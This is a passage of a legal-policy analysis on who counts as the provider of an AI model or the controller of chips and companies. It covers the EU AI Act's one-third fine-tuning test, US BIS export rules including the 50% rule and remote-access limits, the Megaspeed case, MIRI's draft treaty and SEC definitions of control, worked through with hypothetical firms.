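The tracing test leads from "placing on the market" to "making available on the market", which means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Placing is the first such supply. Neither definition depends on who the provider is, and L's contracts and server logs can show when it first sold access to a customer in France. The test therefore ends in an outside criterion, though a less exact one than a number. A judge might have to decide whether a university that gives a model away is engaged in commercial activity, but could draw on EU product law, which already uses these terms, and on the Commission's general guidance about them.

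The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. L could therefore be the provider of a model it never supplies to customers. It is less clear whether this covers a model that L uses only to help its own researchers.

The definitions are also slightly circular. A model used for research or development before anyone places it on the market is not a "general-purpose AI model", but placing on the market means the first supply of such a model. The circularity matters little because the exception also requires the model to be in use for research, development or prototyping, so it no longer applies once L sells access to the public.

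A bigger difficulty is that L might have to notify the European Commission before it is a provider under a literal reading of the definition. A provider must give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before the main training run begins, which might be months before L places anything on the market. The Commission evidently counts companies that intend to release a model as providers. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) supports the Commission's broader reading by noting that providers can predict the total in advance. California avoided the problem by covering planned training runs.

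### The one-third test

Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the text doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes that model's provider. The European Commission considers the fine-tuner a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

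L trained its model with 1.2 x 10^26 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 4 x 10^25. F used 2 x 10^25, half the threshold, so the test does not make F the provider of its version. Firm G, which used exactly 4 x 10^25 in the earlier example, is not a provider under the test either, because the test requires more than a third. However, the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. If L's true total were 30% lower, at 8.4 x 10^25, the threshold would fall to 2.8 x 10^25, which would put G above it but not F.

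If the fine-tuner cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 x 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 x 10^22) for other general-purpose models. Whether F counts as a provider therefore depends on what it can find out about L's training.

| What F can establish about L's model | Threshold for F | Does the test make F a provider? |
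|---|---|---|
| Training took 1.2 x 10^26 operations | 4 x 10^25 | No |
| Training took more than 10^26 operations | More than 3.3 x 10^25 | No |
| The model has systemic risk, but F cannot estimate its compute | 3.3 x 10^24 | Yes; F used six times as much |

So L could make F a provider by keeping a figure secret. F may be able to protect itself with L's Californian transparency report, which shows that L passed 10^26 operations, enough to put F in the second row.

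The lower threshold is more useful to Airbnb, which could not work out the cumulative compute for a fine-tuned version of Qwen. In the EU, once Airbnb knows whether the model has systemic risk, it can compare the compute it used for fine-tuning with a fixed figure.

If a fine-tuner passes the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of its version. The original provider keeps its own duties. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that both companies may need to comply.

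The guidelines date from 18 July 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists the Commission's AI guidelines up to July 2026, shows no revised version.

### Who did the modifying?

The one-third test applies only to a company that is separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. When L updates its own model, the result counts as the same model no matter how much compute L uses, and L remains its provider.

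It can be hard to say who made a modification. Suppose F chooses the training data and pays for the work, but L runs the fine-tuning on its own service and keeps the weights. The European Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model. If L is the modifier, F would not become a provider even if the work took 5 x 10^25 operations, although F would become one if it did the same work on its own copy.

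The footnote does not define control. If F stored the weights but L could require F to delete them, the dispute over SB 1047's shutdown duty could recur in the EU as a dispute over who made a modification.

### Is a third the right amount?

The European Commission gives a technical reason for using a fraction and not a fixed number. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) multiplied by the number of training examples. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of examples in the original training, and d the number that the fine-tuner adds. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is then

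(N x d) / (N x D) = d / D

The size of the model cancels out, so a fine-tuner in effect crosses the threshold by using more than a third as much data as the original developer. If L trained on 12 trillion words, F could train on up to 4 trillion more without crossing the threshold. A fixed compute threshold would have been easier to reach with a large model, since each extra example takes more compute.

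The obvious objection is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal, for example by removing its safeguards. A firm could also teach a model specialised virology skills with far less than a third of the original amount of data. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1 raises a similar doubt about compute thresholds in general. Comparing data also works less well for reinforcement learning, where a model may make many attempts at each example.

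The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It also accepts that few modifications may currently pass the one-third threshold, but calls the test "primarily forward-looking" because companies may spend more on modifications in future. It says it may change its approach.

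The Commission's best argument is that L cannot reasonably predict how a modification above the threshold will change the model's systemic risk, so the fine-tuner should assess the new version. This implies that L should consider smaller modifications in its own assessment. That is reasonable for the removal of safeguards, which L can test by fine-tuning its own model before release, but much less reasonable if F trains on secret laboratory data.

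The word "indicative" may leave room for such cases. The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, so the European Commission could argue that a dangerous modification made F a provider even though it took little compute. But the Commission's *General FAQ* is more rigid. It says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. F could reasonably rely on that statement, but neither version would bind a court, and the Commission warns that each case needs its own assessment.

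### Consortia and models kept out of the EU

Suppose L and G build a model together, each contributing 6 x 10^25 operations. When a model is developed for a consortium, the European Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. If L coordinates the work, L would normally have to document the whole model. This is clearer than New York's rule for companies that act together, but the Commission does not define "coordinator", so it may be unclear who the provider is if L and G shared the decisions equally.

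A developer can also try to keep its model out of the EU. Suppose L supplies its model to F in the United States, and F builds it into a product that it sells in Germany. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once F's product is placed there, and L is normally the model's provider. But if L has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, F becomes the provider.

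The one-third test doesn't protect F here. F would be responsible for a model with systemic risk even if it had done no fine-tuning, and it might have no access to the records needed to document L's training. The Commission wants somebody to be responsible for every general-purpose model used in the EU. But Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and F has done neither. F would have a good argument in court that the guidelines go beyond the Act. If F won, and L's exclusion also protected L, the model would have no provider.

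### High-risk systems under Article 25

The Act regulates AI systems separately from models. A system is a product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, that may contain a model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the provider of the system and the provider of the model can be different companies, each with its own duties.

Article 25 determines when another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 84* explains that distributors, importers and others can take on this role under specific conditions. Article 25 gives three main ones:

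- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

None of these conditions depends on compute. If F took a general chatbot that L sells and offered it to employers for ranking job applicants, F would become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything. L would still be the provider of the underlying model but no longer of that system, though it would normally have to cooperate with F and supply the information F needed. L could avoid most of these duties to F by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

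For high-risk systems, then, provider status under the Act depends on what a company did to the product and what the product is for. This covers some changes that use too little compute to meet the one-third test. A change of purpose is also easier to prove than a change in capabilities, because F's advertisements and contracts would show it.

Article 25 does not yet apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this part of the Act will apply to recruitment, credit assessment and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

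### Designating a model

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and L's model used twelve times that number. L may argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, and L must comply while the Commission reviews its arguments.

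The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The guidelines do not require a developer to count the teacher model's compute in distillation, so a capable student model could stay below 10^25 operations. The Commission could still use this power to designate the student model based on its capabilities.

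But designation under the AI Act applies to a model and doesn't determine which company is the provider. Suppose F's fine-tuning gave its version dangerous new skills. The Commission could try to designate that version, but it would still have to decide whether L or F was the provider, and the one-third test weighs against its being F. Under the nuclear treaties, by contrast, the state's decision identifies the operator.

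### Corporate groups

The definition of a provider has no affiliate clause. L is a provider whatever its revenue, and its duties don't depend on whether I or N controls it. The EU therefore avoids the main uncertainty in California's law.

The provider can still be hard to identify when a corporate group divides the work among its companies. Suppose one of L's subsidiaries trains models in the United States and another sells access in the EU under L's brand. Under the guidelines, the training company is probably the provider, because it developed the model and first supplied it to another company for the EU market. But if the sales company ordered the model, it might be the provider instead, because it had the model developed. The Act has no rule that treats the two companies as a single provider.

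The maximum fine also depends on how the Act treats corporate groups. For a model provider, it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent of L's $300 million turnover is $9 million, so L's maximum would be €15 million. If I's turnover counted too, the maximum would be about $3 billion. In competition cases, the Commission can count the turnover of a parent that had decisive influence over the offender. The AI Act's clause on fines for model providers refers only to the provider's turnover, so L could contest the larger figure.

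Group membership does affect who supervises a product. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, also oversees systems built on a model by its provider or by a company in the same group. If L's sister company sells a chatbot based on L's model, the AI Office supervises it. If F sells a similar chatbot, a national authority usually does.

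### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

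Some requests concerned safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 AI companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. The requests were addressed to model providers, as the Act requires, and Mondaq mentions none to investors or cloud companies. The requests don't settle disputes over who is a provider, because a recipient can still deny that it meets the definition.

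The Commission's public statements have also focused on the laboratories. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, told "these providers to get their house in order". He said that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

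A company that wrongly concludes it is not a provider may face the risk of fines for years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a total of ten years. A fine-tuner near the one-third threshold would benefit from keeping its calculations and any figures it received from the original developer.

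Modified copies would be harder to recall. The Commission would request the recall from L, as the model's provider, but L could not delete a copy on F's own machines. The Commission could not use this power against F, because F is not a provider under the one-third test. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes national authorities as responsible for most other AI systems, so one of them would have to act against F's product under the rules for systems.

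## Who counts as controlling the chips and the computing power?

When firm F runs its own copy of L's model, L can't delete that copy, but the owner of F's machines can switch them off. This is one reason governments regulate chips and computing power as well as models. Their rules raise the questions of who controls the hardware and who controls the work it does. For L's training run, cloud company C controls the hardware and L controls the work, but a large data centre can involve more parties. One company may own the building and another may guard it, while others own the computers, protect them from intruders or use their computing power. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how the US Commerce Department split an authorisation for data centres in two to allow for such arrangements.

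Most existing rules on these questions are export controls administered by the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They mainly target China, and BIS has changed its tests several times since 2025.

### The headquarters test

In January 2025 BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to anyone anywhere, with some exceptions. The most generous exception was for companies located in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a company in Berlin could not use it if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, were outside that group. The Berlin subsidiary of a Chinese firm was therefore excluded even if the chips would never leave Germany. Mayer Brown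 (2025), a law firm, described the exclusion as applying to buyers with headquarters in prohibited countries, but the text also excluded subsidiaries of firms from other countries outside the group, such as Brazil.

The framework used the same test for computing work. A chip owner that relied on the allied exception had to promise to get permission before renting the chips to companies from outside the allied group for training the most advanced models. BIS also warned cloud companies that helping such a customer could make them accomplices if the customer later exported the finished weights without a licence. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to do so.

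The headquarters test is easy to apply when one company owns all of another. It is harder when, for example, a Chinese investor holds 30% of C and nobody else holds more than 5%. The investor may decide most shareholder votes, but it's unclear whether that makes it C's ultimate parent. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight had to infer the breadth of the term from a note in a later BIS rule, which tells exporters to find out about "direct or indirect ownership or control" of a data centre's customers. The firm concludes that the note appears to extend "ultimate parent" to control as well as ownership. On that reading the investor could be C's ultimate parent, though a court would again have to decide what control meant.

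BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The headquarters test survived because it is older than the framework, according to BIS guidance reported in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A supplier still needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself operates.

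### The 50% rule

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, and suppliers need a licence to provide them with American goods. A listed company could once avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary, because the law treated the subsidiary as a separate company. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, usually called the 50% rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties.

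The rule is not currently in force. After a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on the last day of that period BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. BIS has not withdrawn or rewritten the rule, so the restrictions will return in January 2027 unless it acts again.

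Suppose Z is on the Entity List and owns 50% of a holding company, H. H owns 50% of a cloud company, C, which owns 50% of a data-centre company, D.

| Company | Who owns 50% of it | Z's economic share | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Z | 50% | Yes, because Z is on the list |
| C | H | 50% x 50% = 25% | Yes, because the rule covers H |
| D | C | 50% x 25% = 12.5% | Yes, because the rule covers C |

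If C paid out $100 million in profits, H would receive $50 million, and Z's share of that would be $25 million. The rule still covers C because it doesn't multiply Z's stake in H by H's stake in C. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains that the owners who count include unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of who owns them. The definition is therefore recursive. It starts with parties designated on the list, and each later step can be worked out from a share register alone.

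C can fall outside the rule even if Z has a bigger economic share in it. If Z owned 60% of H and H owned 49% of C, Z would have 29.4% of C's profits, but the rule would not cover C because H's stake was below half. The rule adds together the stakes of several restricted owners, so if Z also held 1% of C directly, the total would reach 50% and the rule would cover C.

The rule can also miss companies that Z controls. Suppose Z cuts its stake in H from 50% to 49% but keeps the right to appoint H's whole board. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) confirms that the rule depends on ownership, not control, so board seats and management rights don't bring H under it. C would also fall outside the rule, even if H owns all of it, and so could every other company below H in the chain. Likewise, if L were a foreign company and the foundation N were on the Entity List, the rule would not cover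 L, because N appoints L's directors but owns no shares.

The opposite error is possible at exactly 50%. If a German pension fund held the other half of H, Z could block H's decisions but couldn't make them alone, and the rule would still cover both H and C. BIS accepts these errors because exporters can apply the test from ownership records. To reduce the first kind of error, BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared leadership as a red flag that calls for further checks, according to Kharon, which sells data for screening customers. A supplier that learned of Z's 49% stake and control of the board would have to investigate the risk of diversion, but the stake alone would not require a licence.

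### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, under the scheme that Heim and colleagues describe. For a corporate customer, the provider would have had to identify the beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who held at least 25% of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. Someone who sold their shares but kept the power to appoint the board would therefore still have counted as a beneficial owner.

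The table compares this test with the 50% rule when one individual owns all of Z, C is a foreign customer of an American provider, and the provider multiplies indirect stakes.

| Z's position | Does the 50% rule cover C? | Would the proposal identify Z's owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Z owns 50% of H, which owns 50% of C | Yes | Yes, with exactly 25% |
| Z owns 60% of H, which owns 49% of C | No | Yes, with 29.4% |
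| Z owns 49% of H and appoints its board; H owns all of C | No | Yes, on both grounds |
| Z owns no shares, but a contract lets it decide C's policy | No | Yes, if this is substantial control |
| Z owns 20% of C and has no special rights | No | No |

The proposal would have identified more people than the 50% rule covers, but its milder consequences make that breadth easier to justify. Under the 50% rule, C's suppliers need a licence. Under the proposal, the provider would have learned a person's name and then had to check whether any restriction applied to that person.

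Commerce had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration ended in January 2025, and there is no sign that it has taken effect since. Data centres now have to check their customers, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) bases this duty on separate export rules that BIS issued in November 2026, and doesn't mention the earlier proposal.

### Who stood behind Megaspeed?

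Megaspeed International is a data-centre company in Singapore that began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. It and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures repeated by the aggregator Head Topics in *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That made it Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

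American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export control breaches. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has its own inquiry, and officers from both countries visited a site in 2025.

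US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) describes her as the company's former controlling shareholder and notes that Reuters could not verify the espionage claims.

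A loan may also have given the Chinese company Alibaba influence over Megaspeed. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix, which had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year, pledged its whole business as collateral. The Financial Times also reported that Megaspeed had used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner.

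Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, that it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and the Chinese government calls the spying accusations groundless.

On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four related companies on the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing products. This finding does not establish that they had already diverted any, and the document did not name the products or their possible recipients. Commerce will normally refuse licences to supply these companies. Whether the listing covers foreign-made chips is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National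 Security Council official, pointed out that it lacks the usual footnote about them, but a BIS spokesman told reporters that supplying any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

A supplier that checked only Megaspeed's name before that date would have found nothing. It might have found nothing under the headquarters test either, because Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata, is also in Singapore, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. An individual has no headquarters, so if Alice Huang held the controlling stake personally, there may have been no Chinese company at the top of the ownership chain for the supplier to find.

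The 50% rule would have applied only if a listed party owned half of Megaspeed, and the reports don't mention any such owner. The rule also would not have covered Apex's loan, because a lender owns no shares. Apex could perhaps have taken over most of the business after a default, which might have given it considerable influence.

The customer-identification proposal's test comes closest, because it would have required identifying the individual with a quarter of the shares or substantial control. The proposal covered cloud services, so it would not have applied to Nvidia's hardware sales, but a chip seller could have asked for the same information. Honest records would probably have included Alice Huang's name. They would not have shown whether a foreign government directed her, which no ownership test can establish, or whether any chips had left Megaspeed's buildings. A seller has to track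 the chips to know where they are, and Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

Because the 50% rule was suspended, Commerce had to list Megaspeed's subsidiaries by name. If Megaspeed set up another subsidiary today, the restrictions would not automatically apply to it. They would after 10 January if the rule returned.

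### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips by renting time on them instead of buying them. In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send such chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but the rule didn't expressly mention an entity that only rented time on the chips. Demand for chips then rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

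BIS tried to close this gap in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of 15,840, so about 758 of them would reach the threshold. Even at their full theoretical speed, those chips would take five years to train L's model. A Chinese laboratory would therefore cross the threshold long before it rented enough chips to train a comparable model in a few months.

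Under the rule, whether a licence is needed depends on who uses the computing power, but whoever has the hardware must get the licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes an operator that had no part in importing the chips. If C installed its chips in Norway for European customers and later rented 800 of them to a Chinese company, BIS would treat the change of use as a "transfer" within Norway, and C would need a licence even though no chip had moved. If C was already providing that much computing power to Chinese customers before the rule, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

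BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. In its view, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company is the only remote user of a data centre or uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. The two tests can give opposite results.

| C's data centre | Chips rented by one Chinese company | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half the computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
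| 3,000 H100s | 800, or 12.7 million TPP | Yes | No, 27% |
| 600 H100s | 400, or 6.3 million TPP | No | Yes, 67% |

BIS has told companies to report themselves if they broke the older requirement. They have a good reply in earlier BIS guidance, quoted by WilmerHale, which said that providing computing power was not subject to export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. Lawmakers may settle the point for the most advanced chips. Lau and colleagues report that some lawmakers want to attach the revised AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill, and that the act would permanently ban remote access to those chips from China.

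The rule also covers indirect use. Suppose L, an American company, rents chips from C in Norway and trains a model for a Chinese carmaker. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can apply even though L is neither Chinese nor in China. C therefore has to know who L's customers are. In January 2026, BIS had already required applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users based, or with an ultimate parent, in China or seven other places (Federal Register, 2026).

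Data centres are expected to check where a customer is headquartered and whether anyone located in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls it. The second check could identify someone the headquarters test can miss, such as an individual in China who controlled a company in Singapore. But the licence requirement refers only to companies and their ultimate parents, so C might discover such an individual and still not know whether it needed a licence.

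For five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), the rule requires a licence for the chips themselves, whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company could therefore receive chips in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor could not. The American company would still need a licence if it rented too much computing power to Chinese customers.

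### What can a cloud provider see?

These duties depend on information that C may not have. Heim and colleagues expect billing records and basic technical data to reveal large-scale training, and an example shows how far such records go. Suppose C's bills show that L rented 35,000 H100s for 100 days. Each chip can perform up to 9.9 x 10^14 operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the most L could have done is

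35,000 x 9.9 x 10^14 x 8.64 x 10^6 = about 3 x 10^26 operations

In real training runs, chips operate well below their theoretical speed. At 40% of that speed, L would have used 1.2 x 10^26 operations, but at 30% it would have used only 9 x 10^25 and stayed below California's threshold. C can't tell from the bills which of these happened. It would need measurements of how heavily the chips were used, which it can collect without reading L's code or data.

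L could also split the work between C and another provider. Each provider would then see about 6 x 10^25 operations, so neither would have reason to report a run above 10^26. An authority could find the total only by combining their records, which is a good reason to require providers to keep those records and to give each customer's legal name.

Technical data are less useful for the indirect part of the BIS rule. C can see that L is training something large, but not that a Chinese carmaker has ordered the model. That information is in L's contracts, so C has to ask L and rely on its answer. According to WilmerHale, if a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation. Nvidia could then refuse to sell to C. This gives honest providers a strong reason to question their customers, but a customer that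 lies about its own clients may still get through.

### A treaty that starts with the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is MIRI's companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI presents the draft as an illustration and calls its numbers best guesses. The draft contains no rule about headquarters, shares or revenue.

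A "covered chip cluster" is one with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which have a combined TPP of 253,440, about 2% of the BIS threshold for remote access. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network lets them share work. Governments would have to move every covered cluster to a site declared to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which would monitor it.

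Who owns the chips makes no difference. One of the draft's examples is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. If a different company owned each server, each company would have only eight chips, below the limit of 16, but the servers together would still be a covered cluster. Companies therefore couldn't avoid the limit by dividing chips among subsidiaries. But the definition begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and read literally, 17 H100s in 17 different cities would qualify as such a set. The drafters evidently didn't intend this, because a later article allows smaller stocks to stay outside declared sites if nobody combines or networks them. A final text should remove "any set of AI chips" or explain it.

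The treaty would bind states, not companies. Each party would have to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, both its own and those of "any entity within its jurisdiction". L's run was 120 times that limit. For further training of an existing model the limit is 10^23, which F exceeded by a factor of 200. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would fall under a licensing regime in which the state is the applicant. A government would have to report any such run to the agency in advance, and the agency could refuse it. If the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead.

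Renting chips across borders would usually make two states responsible. Suppose L is in country A and rents chips from C in country B, and both countries have joined the treaty. A must stop L, which is within its jurisdiction, from training above the limit. B must keep C's cluster under monitoring and prevent dangerous development within its borders. B would have these duties even if A had not joined. The draft does not settle which company is the controlling party. It leaves each country to decide which company to punish, so B's legislature would have to choose between L, which ordered the work, and C, which ran the machines.

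MIRI's draft also defines "methods used to create frontier models" broadly, as the methods used in AI development, such as training algorithms and the selection of data. It excludes methods such as prompting that don't change a trained model's parameters. The definition isn't circular, although the article on definitions never defines "frontier model". Tracing the definition's terms leads to "AI", which the draft defines as a system that performs tasks requiring abilities such as planning and learning, and then to ordinary words, without returning to "frontier model".

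The main problem is that the word "frontier" has no effect. A new way to select data for a small spam filter would count as a method used to create frontier models, even if nobody had used it on one. The breadth may be deliberate, since researchers often test a method on small models before they apply it to large ones. But a scientist who read only the phrase would expect a much narrower rule. Narrowing it by defining a frontier model as one created with these methods would be circular if the methods were themselves defined as those used to create frontier models. A numerical threshold would avoid this, for example by limiting the phrase to methods that developers had used to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, but it would miss methods that nobody had yet tried at that scale.

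## How do securities, banking, investment and communications law define control of a company?

Laboratory L's duties can depend on who controls L, but neither California's SB 53 nor the main federal bills define control of a company. American regulators have defined control of other businesses since the 1930s, and a legislature could borrow one of their definitions. In the example, investor I holds 30% of L's votes and the foundation N appoints most of L's board. Suppose N appoints five of the nine directors and the shareholders elect the other four.

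### Securities law: power over management and policies

Rule 405 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Casemine reproduces, defines control as the power to direct the "management and policies" of a person or company, or to have somebody else direct them. The power can come from votes, a contract or any other source. The tracing test leads from "control" to "direct", an ordinary word, so the definition isn't circular. But L can learn little from it about where control begins, which a court has to work out from the facts.

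Congress deliberately left "control" undefined in both of its main securities statutes, according to Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*. Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, quotes a House report on the Securities Act of 1933, which explained that control did not depend on "a mathematical formula of 51 percent of voting power". A year later, another House report supported leaving the word undefined because it was "difficult if not impossible" to list every way of exerting control. The SEC wrote a common definition for the two statutes in 1948.

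A 30% stake can be enough to elect a board because some of the other shareholders don't vote. Suppose N had no role and shareholders elected the whole board. If the holders of 60% of the other shares voted, they would cast 42% of all possible votes and I would cast 30%. A majority of that 72% would be anything above 36%, so I would need only about one in seven of the others' votes. If turnout among the others fell below 43%, I would win without any of their votes.

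Much smaller shareholdings have sometimes been enough for control. In the 1930s a Delaware court found that Charles Guth controlled the company Loft, although Laster estimates that he owned only about 11% of its stock. The judge relied mainly on Guth's position as president and his dominance over the other directors.

Because N appoints five of L's nine directors, I can elect at most four. N probably controls L under Rule 405, because its appointees can outvote the other directors and the rule doesn't require N to own shares. I probably doesn't control L unless it has another source of power, such as a loan agreement that lets it approve L's budget. The rule doesn't prevent I and N from both having control.

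This approach leaves uncertainty about who has control. Laster quotes a securities lawyer, A. A. Sommer, who wrote in 1966 that decades of rulings had produced "no mathematical standard, no slide rule computation". Lawyers had to consider a company's whole situation and some of its history. According to vLex's *Control Person Liability*, federal courts still disagree over who is a "control person" under the securities laws. One appeals court held that a contractual right to acquire control was not enough for liability. On that view, an option to buy another 30% of L would not make I a control person until the option was exercised.

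In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Disclaimer of control* (1947) partly addresses close cases by letting a company deny in its SEC filing that control exists, if that is open to reasonable doubt and the company sets out the relevant facts. L could report I's 30% stake and board seats while denying that I controlled it. The denial wouldn't bind a court, but the SEC would at least know about the stake. A similar clause in an AI law would be useful where a laboratory now decides privately whose revenue to count.

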